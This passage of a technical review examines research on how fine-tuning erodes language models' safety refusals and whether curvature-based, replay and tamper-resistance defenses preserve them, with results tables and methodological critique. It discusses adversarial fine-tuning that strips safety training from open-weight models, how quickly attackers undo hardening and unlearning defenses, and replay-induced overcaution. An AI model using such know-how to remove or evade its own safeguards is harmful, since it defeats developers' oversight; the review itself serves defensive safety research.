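The loss may also have little to do with refusing. Before fine-tuning, it averaged 11.35 on harmful content for Llama-2-7B and 13.11 for Qwen2.5-7B. If these are averages per token in nats, both are higher than the loss from guessing uniformly at random from each model's vocabulary, which would be about 10.4 for Llama and 11.9 for Qwen.

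The correlation between the original and fine-tuned models' losses has a similar problem. Across individual harmful examples, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.995, usually far higher than on other kinds of data. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) also listed values of 0.771 for a Mistral model and 0.799 for Gemma 2 in their preprint but omitted them from the published version. For Qwen, the correlation was 0.994 while the model was unsafe and 0.996 after its safety was restored. Because it barely changed when refusals disappeared and returned, the correlation can't show whether they were erased or only overridden.

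### Restoring refusals through flat directions

The restoration method makes more direct use of curvature. Bach and colleagues want to raise the loss on 50 harmful examples without raising the loss on the benign task by more than a small amount, 0.1 by default. They compute the step

Δ = H⁻¹ g,

where g is the gradient of the harmful loss and H is the Hessian of the benign loss. Influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects the weights, use the same formula. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the step short where the benign loss is sharp and long where it is flat.

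For example, let H be diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and let g be (1, 1). The step is (0.01, 1), which raises the harmful loss by 1.01 and the benign loss by about 0.5. A plain gradient step that raises the harmful loss by the same amount is (0.505, 0.505), and it raises the benign loss by about 12.9.

Since H is too large to invert, Bach and colleagues restrict the calculation to the LoRA weights and use L-BFGS, which approximates the inverse from recent steps and the gradient changes they caused. Ten pairs of steps and gradient changes are enough, some from harmful data. They repeat the procedure three times. The table shows the share of 382 harmful requests that got unsafe answers, and accuracy on school math, for models fine-tuned on Dolly with LoRA.

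| Model | Unsafe, original | Unsafe, fine-tuned | Unsafe, restored | Math, original | Math, fine-tuned | Math, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% | 76.4% | 60.2% | 75.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 20.1% | 19.6% | 22.1% |

The loss on Dolly rose by 0.1 to 0.2, so the models lost a little of what they had just learned. Restoration was less complete after full fine-tuning, where the unsafe share fell from 42.0% to 10.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 52.0% to 22.5% for Llama-2-7B.

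These results support overriding more strongly than recovery using refusal examples does, because the method only pushes the model away from harmful content and never shows it refusals it could copy. Raising the loss on harmful content is evidently not enough by itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, plain gradient ascent raised that loss to 25.9 and left 24.5% of answers unsafe, while the curvature method raised it to 15.5 and left 3.0% unsafe.

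However, each update also shrinks the LoRA weights toward zero, and at zero the model is the original safety-trained one. Some of the recovery may therefore come from undoing the fine-tuning, which would also explain the rise in the Dolly loss and the return of math skills. Bach and colleagues don't report a run that applies only the shrinkage.

The restored refusals were also weaker than the originals. With the four-token openings, the restored Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 63.0% of requests, compared with 47.4% for the original model and 78.4% for the fine-tuned one. If restoration had only uncovered the old behavior, the restored model should have resisted these openings about as well as the original did.

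### Easy to recover or easy to learn?

Another explanation for quick relearning is that refusal is easy to learn. Pretrained models already separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a refusal is a short, uniform answer. Ten examples might be enough to link harmful prompts to refusals in a model that had never refused anything. This explanation fits the Llama model that refused again while scoring near chance on MMLU, and the single example that made models safer than they were originally.

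Some evidence points the other way. The base models that Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues trained on 1,000 stock refusals still gave many harmful answers, so a model that recovers after ten examples seems to have a large head start. But those base models also had to learn to answer thousands of harmless instructions, while a recovery run on safety examples alone has no competing training data.

The missing control is a model that never had safety training. A researcher could train two versions of one base model to follow instructions, but train only one of them to refuse. Both would then get the same benign fine-tuning and the same ten safety examples. If the version without safety training reached an ASR of 0% just as quickly, fast recovery would not be evidence that the old behavior had survived. If it needed several hundred examples, something from safety training must have remained in the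 other version. The test should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so that blanket refusal doesn't count as recovery. The same two models could also show whether the apology prefix works without earlier safety training.

A simpler check uses only the damaged model. The researcher would teach it an arbitrary new response to harmful requests, such as replying with a weather report, and count the examples required. If ten are enough for that too, relearning refusal in ten examples isn't evidence that the original behavior survived.

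## Does protecting high-curvature weights keep safety behaviors?

If a refusal depends on high-curvature weights, keeping those weights nearly unchanged during fine-tuning should preserve it. This is an indirect test of curvature because it alters the fine-tuning instead of predicting its effects. Continual-learning researchers have penalized changes to high-curvature weights since 2016, and some now do so to protect refusals.

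Any penalty on moving the weights makes the update smaller, and a smaller update usually does less damage. A curvature-based penalty must therefore preserve safety behaviors better than a penalty that ignores curvature, at the same performance on the new task, before we can credit curvature for the result. If it doesn't, a poor curvature estimate or a badly chosen penalty strength could still be hiding the benefit of using the true curvature.

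### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived elastic weight consolidation (EWC) from Bayesian statistics. Suppose a network learns task A and then task B from the datasets D_A and D_B. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the weights θ after both:

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − constant.

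The first term on the right is minus the ordinary loss on task B. The second contains everything the network needs to retain from task A, so a learner who knew it could throw A's data away. It is too complicated to compute for a real network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian centered on θ_A, the weights at the end of task A. There the log-probability has no slope, and the Fisher gives its curvature. Keeping only the diagonal leads to the EWC loss:

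loss = loss on B + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)².

With λ = 1, the penalty is the quadratic formula for predicted damage, with the diagonal in place of the full Fisher.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With plain training, the network quickly forgot the first task. As a control, they tried a penalty that protected all weights equally. This reduced the forgetting, but the network could no longer learn the second task properly. With EWC, it learned the second task and kept the first. On sets of ten Atari games, agents with EWC learned to play several, while agents without it never learned more than one.

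The derivation covers two tasks. For a third, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested using two penalties, one centered on the weights after task A and one on the weights after task B. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) showed that this counts task A twice, because the first penalty already influenced the weights after task B. The consistent version uses one penalty, centered on the weights after the most recently completed task and weighted by the sum of the Fisher values from all earlier tasks.

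Suppose task A favors 0 for a single weight and task B favors 1, with equal curvature. Training on B with the EWC penalty ends at 0.5. During task C, Huszár's penalty pulls the weight toward 0.5, while the two separate penalties, centered on 0 and 0.5, together pull it toward 0.25. If a company fine-tunes a model repeatedly, the separate penalties would mistakenly favor the oldest task, which here is safety. This mistake doesn't affect experiments with a single round of fine-tuning.

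### EWC and replay on refusals

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated safety training as the first task and training on a customer's data as the second. For the first task, they trained the base version of LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 examples from the public WildJailbreak dataset. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that sound dangerous.

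They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA for three passes on one of three benign tasks: 5,000 school math problems, 5,000 movie-review sentences to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python coding tasks. A safety classifier judged the model's answers to harmful requests from three benchmarks.

They compared plain fine-tuning with EWC and five other continual-learning methods:

- **DER** (dark experience replay) stores safety examples along with the safety-trained model's output scores, and penalizes changes in those scores.
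- **A-GEM** (averaged gradient episodic memory) stores safety examples and removes the part of an update that would raise the loss on them.
- **Refresh Learning** replays stored safety examples and adds a short unlearning step before each update.
- **LwF** (learning without forgetting) stores no safety examples. It penalizes changes in the model's last hidden state on the new task's data.
- **MagMax** merges the weight changes from safety training and fine-tuning afterwards, keeping the larger change for each weight.

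The stored sets were 5% of the size of the new data. The table gives the average ASR and the score on the new task.

| Method | Math: ASR | Math: score | Sentiment: ASR | Sentiment: score | Code: ASR | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8 | 6.2% | 95.4 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8 | 1.6% | 92.2 | 8.7% | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4 | 2.1% | 94.5 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
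| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8 | 2.2% | 90.4 | 9.3% | 14.6 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6 | 1.6% | 95.4 | 0.4% | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.7% | 94.4 | 0.5% | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0 | 0.2% | 87.3 | 0.0% | 20.1 |

On math, EWC lowered the ASR by only about a third, while DER brought it close to zero. On code, EWC preserved most refusals but cut the coding score from 20.7% to 8.5%. That is a drop from 34 to 14 of the benchmark's 164 problems, which is too large to be chance. A-GEM preserved more refusals than EWC with no loss of coding skill.

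The comparison favors replay methods, because DER, A-GEM and Refresh Learning use safety examples throughout fine-tuning, while EWC uses only a summary of them. LwF is a fairer comparison to EWC because it doesn't store safety examples either. Its ASR stayed below 5% on every task, and EWC beat it only on sentiment, where plain fine-tuning did little damage.

Replay can also make a model overcautious. Alssum and colleagues measured this only in runs with harmful data mixed in. In those runs, the DER models refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

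Refresh Learning also uses the Fisher, scaling each movement in its unlearning step by the inverse of the safety Fisher so that the weights move mostly in flat directions. Its attack success rate (ASR) was at most 0.5 points lower than DER's, and it scored 7 points lower on sentiment. Any extra protection from curvature was small, though DER had left little room for improvement.

### Why EWC may have done badly

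One likely cause is that EWC uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. In the earlier example, raising two weights together was harmless and moving them apart was harmful, but the diagonal gives both changes the same penalty. EWC would therefore penalize the harmless change and penalize the harmful one only half as much as it should. If the coordinates were instead the sum and difference of the weights, the same Fisher matrix would be diagonal, and EWC would work as intended.

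Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tested such a change of coordinates in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, but they froze weights instead of penalizing their movement. They recorded the inputs to each weight matrix on harmful prompts paired with refusals, then rotated the matrix to align its coordinates with the main directions of those inputs. In each matrix, they froze the coordinates with the largest average gradients on safety examples. This average is closely related to the diagonal empirical Fisher.

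After fine-tuning with nothing frozen, a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 53.8%, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts built to get around refusals). Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the original weights lowered the ASR to 34.0%, 21.4% and 18.4%, respectively. Freezing 10% of the rotated coordinates lowered it to 14.7%.

The rotation helped less in the released chat version of the model. The ASR was 20.8% with nothing frozen, 9.2% with important weights frozen in the original coordinates, and 6.9% with the rotation. Math accuracy also fell slightly, from 41.2% to 40.4% and then 39.0%, so some of the extra safety may have come from the model learning less. These results suggest that EWC's diagonal approximation is a plausible weakness, but the size of the rotation's effect varies a lot.

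Another weakness is that EWC measures curvature only once, at the safety-trained weights, and keeps using those values as fine-tuning changes the weights. Those values would not have reflected the sharpening that Guo and colleagues measured in Llama's last layer after benign fine-tuning.

LoRA could make this worse. It multiplies two small matrices, B and A, and B usually starts at zero. While B is zero, changing A has no effect on the output, so the Fisher values for A are all zero and EWC doesn't restrain A. Once B moves, changing A does affect the output. Alssum and colleagues don't say whether they applied the penalty to the two matrices, to their product, or to an adapter left over from safety training. Only the last two would avoid this problem.

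EWC may also have given too little weight to refusals, because the empirical Fisher nearly vanishes on confident answers. Guo and colleagues measured a hundredfold drop in curvature after extra safety training, which would make the penalty a hundred times weaker at a fixed λ. Half of Alssum and colleagues' safety data consists of harmless requests, whose answers are less predictable. If they computed an empirical Fisher on the whole set, those answers may have dominated it, and EWC would then have mostly protected the model's ability to answer harmless questions.

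Finally, λ may have been wrong. Huszár notes that in the Bayesian derivation, λ equals the number of examples in the old task. That assumes a loss summed over the new examples. Training software usually averages the loss instead, so λ becomes the ratio of old examples to new ones, which would be 2 for math and sentiment and 1 for code. Few people use these values, because the approximations behind them are poor, and the best λ also depends on how one computes the Fisher.

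Alssum and colleagues don't report what value they used for λ, which sets the strength of the EWC penalty, or any search over values. Their penalty looks too weak for math, where the model kept its skill but lost its refusals, and too strong for code. One result per task can't show how well EWC would perform with the best λ. Repeating each run with ten values of λ, and again with the Fisher values shuffled randomly among the weights, would show whether using curvature works better than simply limiting how far the weights move.

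### Protecting directions in LoRA updates

In *AlignGuard-LoRA*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) protect whole directions rather than individual weights. They compute an empirical Fisher for each layer and select the sharpest directions that together account for 80% of the curvature. During training, they split each LoRA update into a part inside those directions and a part outside. A Fisher-weighted penalty restrains the first part, a milder penalty stabilizes the second, and two more terms discourage the parts from changing the same weights or pointing the same way.

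On a custom set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, the method reduced the loss of safety by up to 50% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with little or no drop in performance on standard language tasks. Removing single components of the method made the loss of safety 8% to 15% worse, and removing the split made it 22% worse. The tests used one Llama 3 model.

These gains are weak evidence about safety curvature, because Das and colleagues define the Fisher on the new task's loss. The new task's gradients mostly point along that matrix's sharpest directions. Penalizing movement along those directions slows learning of the new task, which would protect refusals even if the directions had no particular connection to safety.

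In one direct check, they moved the weights along single directions and report a strong correlation between a direction's curvature and the resulting drop in refusals, but they give no coefficient. They also describe the Fisher inconsistently, in one place as covering all of a layer's parameters and in another as a matrix with only 64 or 128 rows, so it is unclear exactly which directions they protected.

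The experiments compare AlignGuard-LoRA with ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning, but not with EWC or replay. The harmless prompts come from a general-knowledge exam and rarely sound dangerous, so they would not show whether the model had become overcautious. Das and colleagues warn that the results depend on several settings, including the penalty strengths and the number of protected directions.

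### Safety classifiers

Companies also use separate classifiers to screen requests before a chatbot answers them. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three of these classifiers on 2,000 Alpaca examples with a memory-saving form of LoRA. They counted refusals by searching the answers to 20 harmful prompts for keywords.

| Classifier | Refusals before | After plain fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with their defense |
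|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (2B) | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| LlamaGuard 3 (8B) | 5% | 15% | 25% |

Their defense first runs harmful and harmless prompts through the original classifier. At selected layers, it finds 32 directions that capture the difference between the two groups and the main variation within them. During fine-tuning, it penalizes movement of the hidden states along those directions. The penalty becomes stronger when its gradient conflicts with the new task's gradient and weaker when the two agree.

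Hossain and colleagues say they weight the 32 directions by Fisher information, but they calculate each weight as the average squared size of the hidden state along that direction. A Fisher weight would use the squared gradient of the log-probability along that direction. A hidden state can be large along a direction that has almost no effect on the answer, so this defense isn't a test of curvature.

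Granite Guardian's collapse also went beyond a loss of refusal. After fine-tuning, it complied with none of the 20 requests, and all of its answers were off-topic or incoherent. In the last layer tested, the distance between its average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00. It processed every prompt almost identically, so it no longer worked as a classifier of any kind.

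With 20 prompts, the difference between 85% and 75% is two answers. The keyword search also suits these models poorly, since LlamaGuard "refused" only one request before fine-tuning. A second test, in which another safety classifier judged WildGuard's answers to four benchmarks, is more convincing. WildGuard's ASR rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after plain fine-tuning but fell to 3.6% with the defense. The results include no rival defense, and without a version that weights the 32 directions equally, they don't show whether the weighting helped.

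### Updates that leave refusals alone

Null-space projection replaces a penalty with a hard limit. It allows only those weight changes that have almost no effect on a chosen set of inputs. Suppose the columns of X are the inputs that a weight matrix W receives when the safety-trained model refuses harmful prompts. If the update ΔW satisfies

ΔW X = 0,

the matrix gives the same outputs on those inputs as before.

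*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a second constraint in a method called CWAC (coupled weight and activation constraints). For the last weight matrix W in each layer's feed-forward block, CWAC computes XXᵀ, finds the eigenvectors with eigenvalues close to zero, and projects every gradient for W onto those directions.

The projection is closely related to curvature because XXᵀ is, up to scale, the input factor in the K-FAC approximation to the Fisher. For an update in the null space of XXᵀ, the predicted damage under K-FAC is zero, whatever the output gradients are. The projection therefore protects refusals without estimating those gradients, which are the part of the approximation that shrinks when a refusal is very confident.

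CWAC's second constraint uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a hidden state into many features, few of which are active at once. Peng and colleagues trained it mostly on harmful prompts that the model refused. At each fine-tuning step, they run a batch of harmful prompts through the model and penalize changes in the features linked to safety. This is a form of replay that stores internal features instead of answers.

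They argue that both constraints are necessary because a layer's output can change through its weights or its inputs. For a fixed prompt, though, a layer's inputs change only if fine-tuning has changed the weights in an earlier layer. If projection preserved the outputs of every matrix on every harmful prompt, the second constraint would be redundant. Its benefit must come from the matrices that the projection leaves free, from the eigenvalues that are small but not zero, or from prompts outside the chosen set.

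The table gives the share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers, averaged over fine-tuning on sentiment, news topics and school math. *AsFT*, which limits weight changes away from the direction of safety training, was usually among the strongest of the five rival defenses. SafeInstr is a simple form of replay that mixes safety examples into the new data.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | SafeInstr | AsFT | CWAC |
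|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% | 23.4% | 17.6% | 9.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5% | 34.3% | 33.7% | 24.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2% | 25.4% | 29.5% | 10.1% |

CWAC's average accuracy on the new tasks was within one percentage point of plain fine-tuning for all four models. Versions with only the projection or only the feature penalty also beat most other methods, though combining the two worked best. The projection-only version comes closest here to a successful test of curvature, but Peng and colleagues didn't compare it with EWC or with a projection onto random directions.

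The baselines in this comparison look weak. The Llama-2-7B chat model reached 70.8% math accuracy with plain fine-tuning but only 32.3% with SafeInstr. When Kim and colleagues used the same model and task, SafeInstr lowered accuracy only from 41.2% to 38.4%. The gap between the two plain fine-tuning results is also hard to explain. CWAC's advantage over replay may be smaller than it appears in the table.

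In Kim and colleagues' comparison, freezing rotated coordinates left the Llama-2-7B chat model with an attack success rate of 6.9%, against 13.6% for SafeInstr, at nearly the same math accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B the two methods almost tied, at 5.6% and 6.2%. Protecting weights well therefore appears to be able to match simple replay methods like SafeInstr, so EWC's result on math shouldn't be generalized to every method that protects weights.

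### Flatter training and smaller updates

Guo and colleagues tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM) and LoRA, neither of which identifies safety weights. Before each update, ASAM moves the weights a short distance in a direction that raises the training loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This steers training toward regions where the loss is flat. The table shows results for the Llama model with the larger safety set (Align-10k). This model started with an ASR of 0% and an MMLU score of 63.1%.

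| Training method | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 53.2% | 35.8% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

Guo and colleagues halved the batch size for ASAM, so it made twice as many updates, but it still reduced the damage. It helped more in the matching Qwen model, where the ASR after 100 examples was 24.5% with ASAM and 67.5% without it. In Llama with the smaller safety set, the ASR was still 77.6% with ASAM, compared with 85.7% for full fine-tuning.

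Guo and colleagues attribute these benefits to lower sharpness in the layers near the output. But ASAM seeks flat regions of the loss on Alpaca, where the loss on refusals can still be steep. Guo and colleagues report changes in safety curvature only after full fine-tuning, so they haven't shown that either method reduced it.

If ASAM and LoRA changed the model less overall, that would also explain the results. MMLU scores fell less with ASAM and hardly at all with LoRA, so both methods preserved abilities other than safety. LoRA also had a different learning rate and batch size, and Guo and colleagues don't report how well each model learned to follow the Alpaca examples. Without that measure, we can't tell how much of LoRA's protection comes from learning less.

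### Penalizing changes in the answers

EWC's penalty approximates how much the model's answers have changed, while DER measures the change directly by running the current model on stored safety prompts and comparing its output scores with the stored ones. DER needs no Fisher matrix, and its measurements don't go out of date as the weights move.

DER also avoids the problem with confident refusals. It penalizes the squared change in logits, so the same fall in the refusal logit adds the same penalty whether the refusal started at 99.9% or 90% probability. A penalty on KL divergence would also respond to the actual change in the model's outputs, but it would stay small until a confident refusal had weakened considerably. None of the seven methods Alssum and colleagues compared uses KL divergence directly.

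A-GEM is the most revealing comparison for curvature. It uses only gradients, and at the safety-trained weights the gradient of the safety loss should be close to zero. Once fine-tuning has moved the weights by Δ, however, that gradient becomes approximately

g ≈ HΔ,

where H is the Hessian of the safety loss. Take a model with curvatures of 100 and 0.01 along its two weights, and move them by 0.1 and 1. The gradient is then (10, 0.01). If the next update would push the first weight further, A-GEM removes nearly all of that push and leaves the second weight almost free.

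A-GEM therefore gets the effect of the full Hessian, including interactions between weights, with fresh gradients at every step. Its ASR was below 2% on all three tasks. This shouldn't work if fine-tuning erased refusals for reasons unrelated to the local shape of the safety loss. EWC's poor result on math is better evidence against a diagonal estimate made once at the start than against curvature itself. But a forecaster has to rely on an estimate made before fine-tuning, and A-GEM's gradients exist only after it has begun.

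LwF's success is harder to explain this way. It penalizes changes in hidden states on the new task's data, which in the math run was only math problems. The model still refused harmful requests, with an ASR of 2.7%. Limiting change on the new data seems to limit it elsewhere too, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' toy experiment, where divergence on the new data was the best predictor of forgetting. LwF may also have limited learning. Its math score was 20.4, compared with 24.8 for plain fine-tuning, but with 500 test problems that gap could be chance.

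EWC needs no old data during fine-tuning, which is useful when that data is private or too large to keep. This advantage matters less for refusals, because 250 stored examples were enough for DER on math, public datasets contain thousands of refusals, and anyone who computes a safety Fisher must already have some.

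## Does curvature help when someone tries to remove the safety training?

Someone who wants to remove a model's safety training can slip harmful examples into the data for a fine-tuning service, or download an open model and train it privately. Both are adversarial fine-tuning, but the developer has very different options in each case.

A company that runs a fine-tuning service does the training itself, so it can mix refusals into the customer's data, penalize changes to sharp weights, and test the finished model before anyone uses it. Alssum and colleagues study this setting, in which the provider controls everything except the customer's examples.

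With open weights, the developer can act only before release. Whoever downloads the model chooses the data, the optimizer and the length of training, and has no reason to keep a penalty that protects refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on defenses built into the model before release, the only kind that can work in both settings.

### Why the local argument weakens

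Benign data damages refusals as a side effect. Harmful data pairs harmful requests with compliant answers, so every update pushes directly against refusal.

In the two-outcome model, which refuses with probability p and otherwise complies, the loss on the compliant answer is −log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the refusal logit z is p. For a refusal at 99.9%, the slope is 0.999, close to its maximum of 1, while the true Fisher is only 0.001. Harmful data therefore pushes hardest against the refusals where the curvature is lowest.

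The KL divergence from the safety-trained model still starts with zero slope, so the quadratic formula remains correct for very short updates. But the refusal logit starts falling immediately, in proportion to the amount of training. A more confident refusal takes longer to fail, but not by as much as its smaller Fisher would imply. If the logit falls at a rate proportional to the slope of the attacker's loss, a refusal that starts at 99.9% takes about 2.6 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 90%, although its Fisher is 90 times smaller.

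*GradShield* (2026) uses this first-order effect to screen training data. It flags an example if training on it would move the weights against the gradient of a safety score. To save compute, it measures that gradient only at the original model, with a single safety prompt. A provider could run this filter before training without estimating curvature, but someone training open weights would skip it.

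The other problem is how far an attacker can move the weights. Springer and colleagues defend the quadratic formula partly by pointing to training methods that keep a model's outputs close to the original's. A provider can enforce such a limit, but an attacker with the weights can ignore it. The attacker can cancel a hundredfold reduction in curvature by moving the weights ten times as far. At that distance, the original curvature may no longer describe the loss.

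### Harmful examples in a customer's data

Alssum and colleagues replaced 10% of the customer's data with harmful requests and compliant answers. They tested the continual-learning methods that had best balanced safety and task performance on benign data, along with existing defenses such as Lisa, which also trains on safety examples during fine-tuning. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for LLaMA2-7B, including math runs with a larger share of harmful data.

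| Method | Math, 10% harmful | Sentiment, 10% | Code, 10% | Math, 20% | Math, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| DER | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Lisa | 1.8% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| A-GEM | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

DER remained effective in every run and needed few stored safety examples. With 50 examples instead of 250, the attack success rate on math with 10% harmful data was still only 3.5%.

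LwF, which stores no safety examples, stopped working once 20% of the data was harmful. Alssum and colleagues suggest that it fails when the new data differ too much from what the original model learned. Its good results with 10% harmful data are uncertain because all three attack success rates match LwF's published results on benign data to the decimal place, so one set may be a copying error. LwF's attack success rate on math was 12.5% in Mistral-7B and 11.1% in Gemma-2B.

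A-GEM, which in effect uses the full Hessian of the safety loss, prevented most of the damage here but did much better on benign data. Local information about the safety loss therefore seems to help less when the fine-tuning data directly oppose refusal.

Alssum and colleagues left EWC out of this test, so there is no direct result for a curvature penalty on harmful data. The two-outcome model suggests what could go wrong. Suppose z is the only weight, 10% of the examples train the model to comply, and the other examples don't affect z. Let the penalty strength be 2, the value the Bayesian derivation gives for the math data. The table shows where training settles under EWC with the true Fisher and under an equally strong penalty on the actual KL divergence.

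| | Hesitant refusal | Confident refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing before training | 90% | 99.9% |
| After training with EWC | 85% | 17% |
| After training with a KL penalty | 86% | 95% |

EWC preserves the hesitant refusal but loses the confident one, because its penalty uses the curvature at the starting point, which is tiny for the confident refusal. The KL penalty grows more quickly as the refusal weakens, so it stops the weakening early. In this example, the quadratic approximation causes the failure. A provider can avoid it by penalizing changes in the outputs directly, as DER does.

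### How many steps would removal take?

With open weights, the developer can't enforce a penalty, but might still want to know how long the safety training would last. Curvature could in principle help predict this, because it affects how fast gradient descent works. The relevant curvature is that of the loss on compliant answers to harmful requests.

In a simple bowl-shaped loss, the sharpest direction limits the learning rate, because too high a rate makes the steps overshoot and diverge in that direction. Progress is slowest in the flattest direction. The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. If the learning rate is 1 divided by the largest curvature, each step removes 1/κ of the remaining distance in the flattest direction. Halving that distance takes about 69 steps when κ is 100 and about 6,900 when κ is 10,000.

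Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that the classical result only limits how slow training can be. Training can still be fast at a high condition number if most of the necessary movement lies in sharp directions. Their own bounds also include the size of the harmful gradient, and they show that training is slow when the condition number is high and the gradients stay small. The bounds assume a loss that curves upward in every direction, which a language model's loss doesn't. An attacker also doesn't have to reach the minimum, only the point where the model starts complying.

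*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a related formula in which the number of steps grows with the square root of the largest curvature, so quadrupling the curvature doubles the steps. The formula gives enough steps to guarantee success, but a particular run may need fewer. In the paper's experiments, moderate increases in curvature sometimes made training faster because the gradients also became larger.

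They also checked earlier defenses for signs of higher curvature, using the size of the weight matrices as a guide. The matrices were almost the same size as those of the undefended model, even though several defended models took at least five times as many steps to retrain at a low learning rate, so this measure would have missed a large difference in resistance. Neither team estimated a safety-trained model's curvature in advance and then tested whether it predicted how many steps it would take to remove refusals.

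### Hardening a model before release

Developers have also tried to change the loss around a model so that harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. This goal can conflict with protecting refusals from benign fine-tuning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* recommends reducing curvature along the directions that later training is likely to take. But Rosati and colleagues note that a flatter loss also keeps training stable at larger step sizes, which an attacker can use to move the weights further.

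Nguyen and colleagues designed BECON to make the harmful loss flat and badly conditioned. One part of its training objective simulates a small harmful update and penalizes any resulting fall in the harmful loss, which keeps the harmful gradient small. Another part increases an estimate of the condition number. They tested the parts separately on Llama-2-7B, using customer data that was 80% school math and 20% harmful.

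| Safety training | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| With the condition-number part | 20.1% | 15.0% |
| With the small-gradient part | 10.4% | 15.1% |
| With both (BECON) | 3.7% | 15.4% |

Reducing the gradient helped far more than changing the condition number, although combining the two worked best. The test provides little evidence about true curvature, because BECON estimates the condition number from an empirical Fisher built from the gradients of a few small groups of examples.

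The hardened model's protection faded when Nguyen and colleagues trained it on harmful data alone. They compared BECON with RepNoise, which pushes the model's activations on harmful text toward random noise, and TAR, which trains against simulated attacks. The table shows the share of harmful answers after different numbers of passes through the data.

| Defense | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
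|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |

All three ended within four points of one another. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". The hardened model also lost about four points on each of two standard reasoning tests.

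Rosati and colleagues found a similar dependence on training settings in models that had been through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case about hazardous biology. They retrained each model and counted the steps until it scored above 60% on a test of that knowledge. At the lowest learning rate, models from seven of the nine unlearning methods never passed 60% in the full 510 steps. At the highest, models from all nine passed it within 66 steps on average, compared with 10 for the ordinary model.

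Two of the nine methods differed mainly in whether they used sharpness-aware minimization to flatten the loss. At the highest learning rate, the version with flattening lasted 63 steps and the version without it lasted 46, but results varied between seeds by about as much. At three lower rates, the two versions differed by no more than seven steps. Flattening therefore added little here, though these methods were tested on forgetting facts, and the result may not apply to refusal.

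Rosati and colleagues think that many of the older defenses work by leaving the model in a locally flat region. When they made the loss sharper without changing the models' answers, five of seven defended models relearned the material the defenses were meant to block within about 75 steps. Before the change, those models had resisted relearning it for 510 steps. Their own defense raises curvature so far that any further training, including benign fine-tuning, breaks the model. They prove that an informed attacker can undo any defense of this type, though the resulting model is larger.

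In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether defenses survive longer training. They applied six defenses to each of four open models. Three of the defenses train the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights or activations. They then fine-tuned every model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at three learning rates. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how useful they were to the harmful request.

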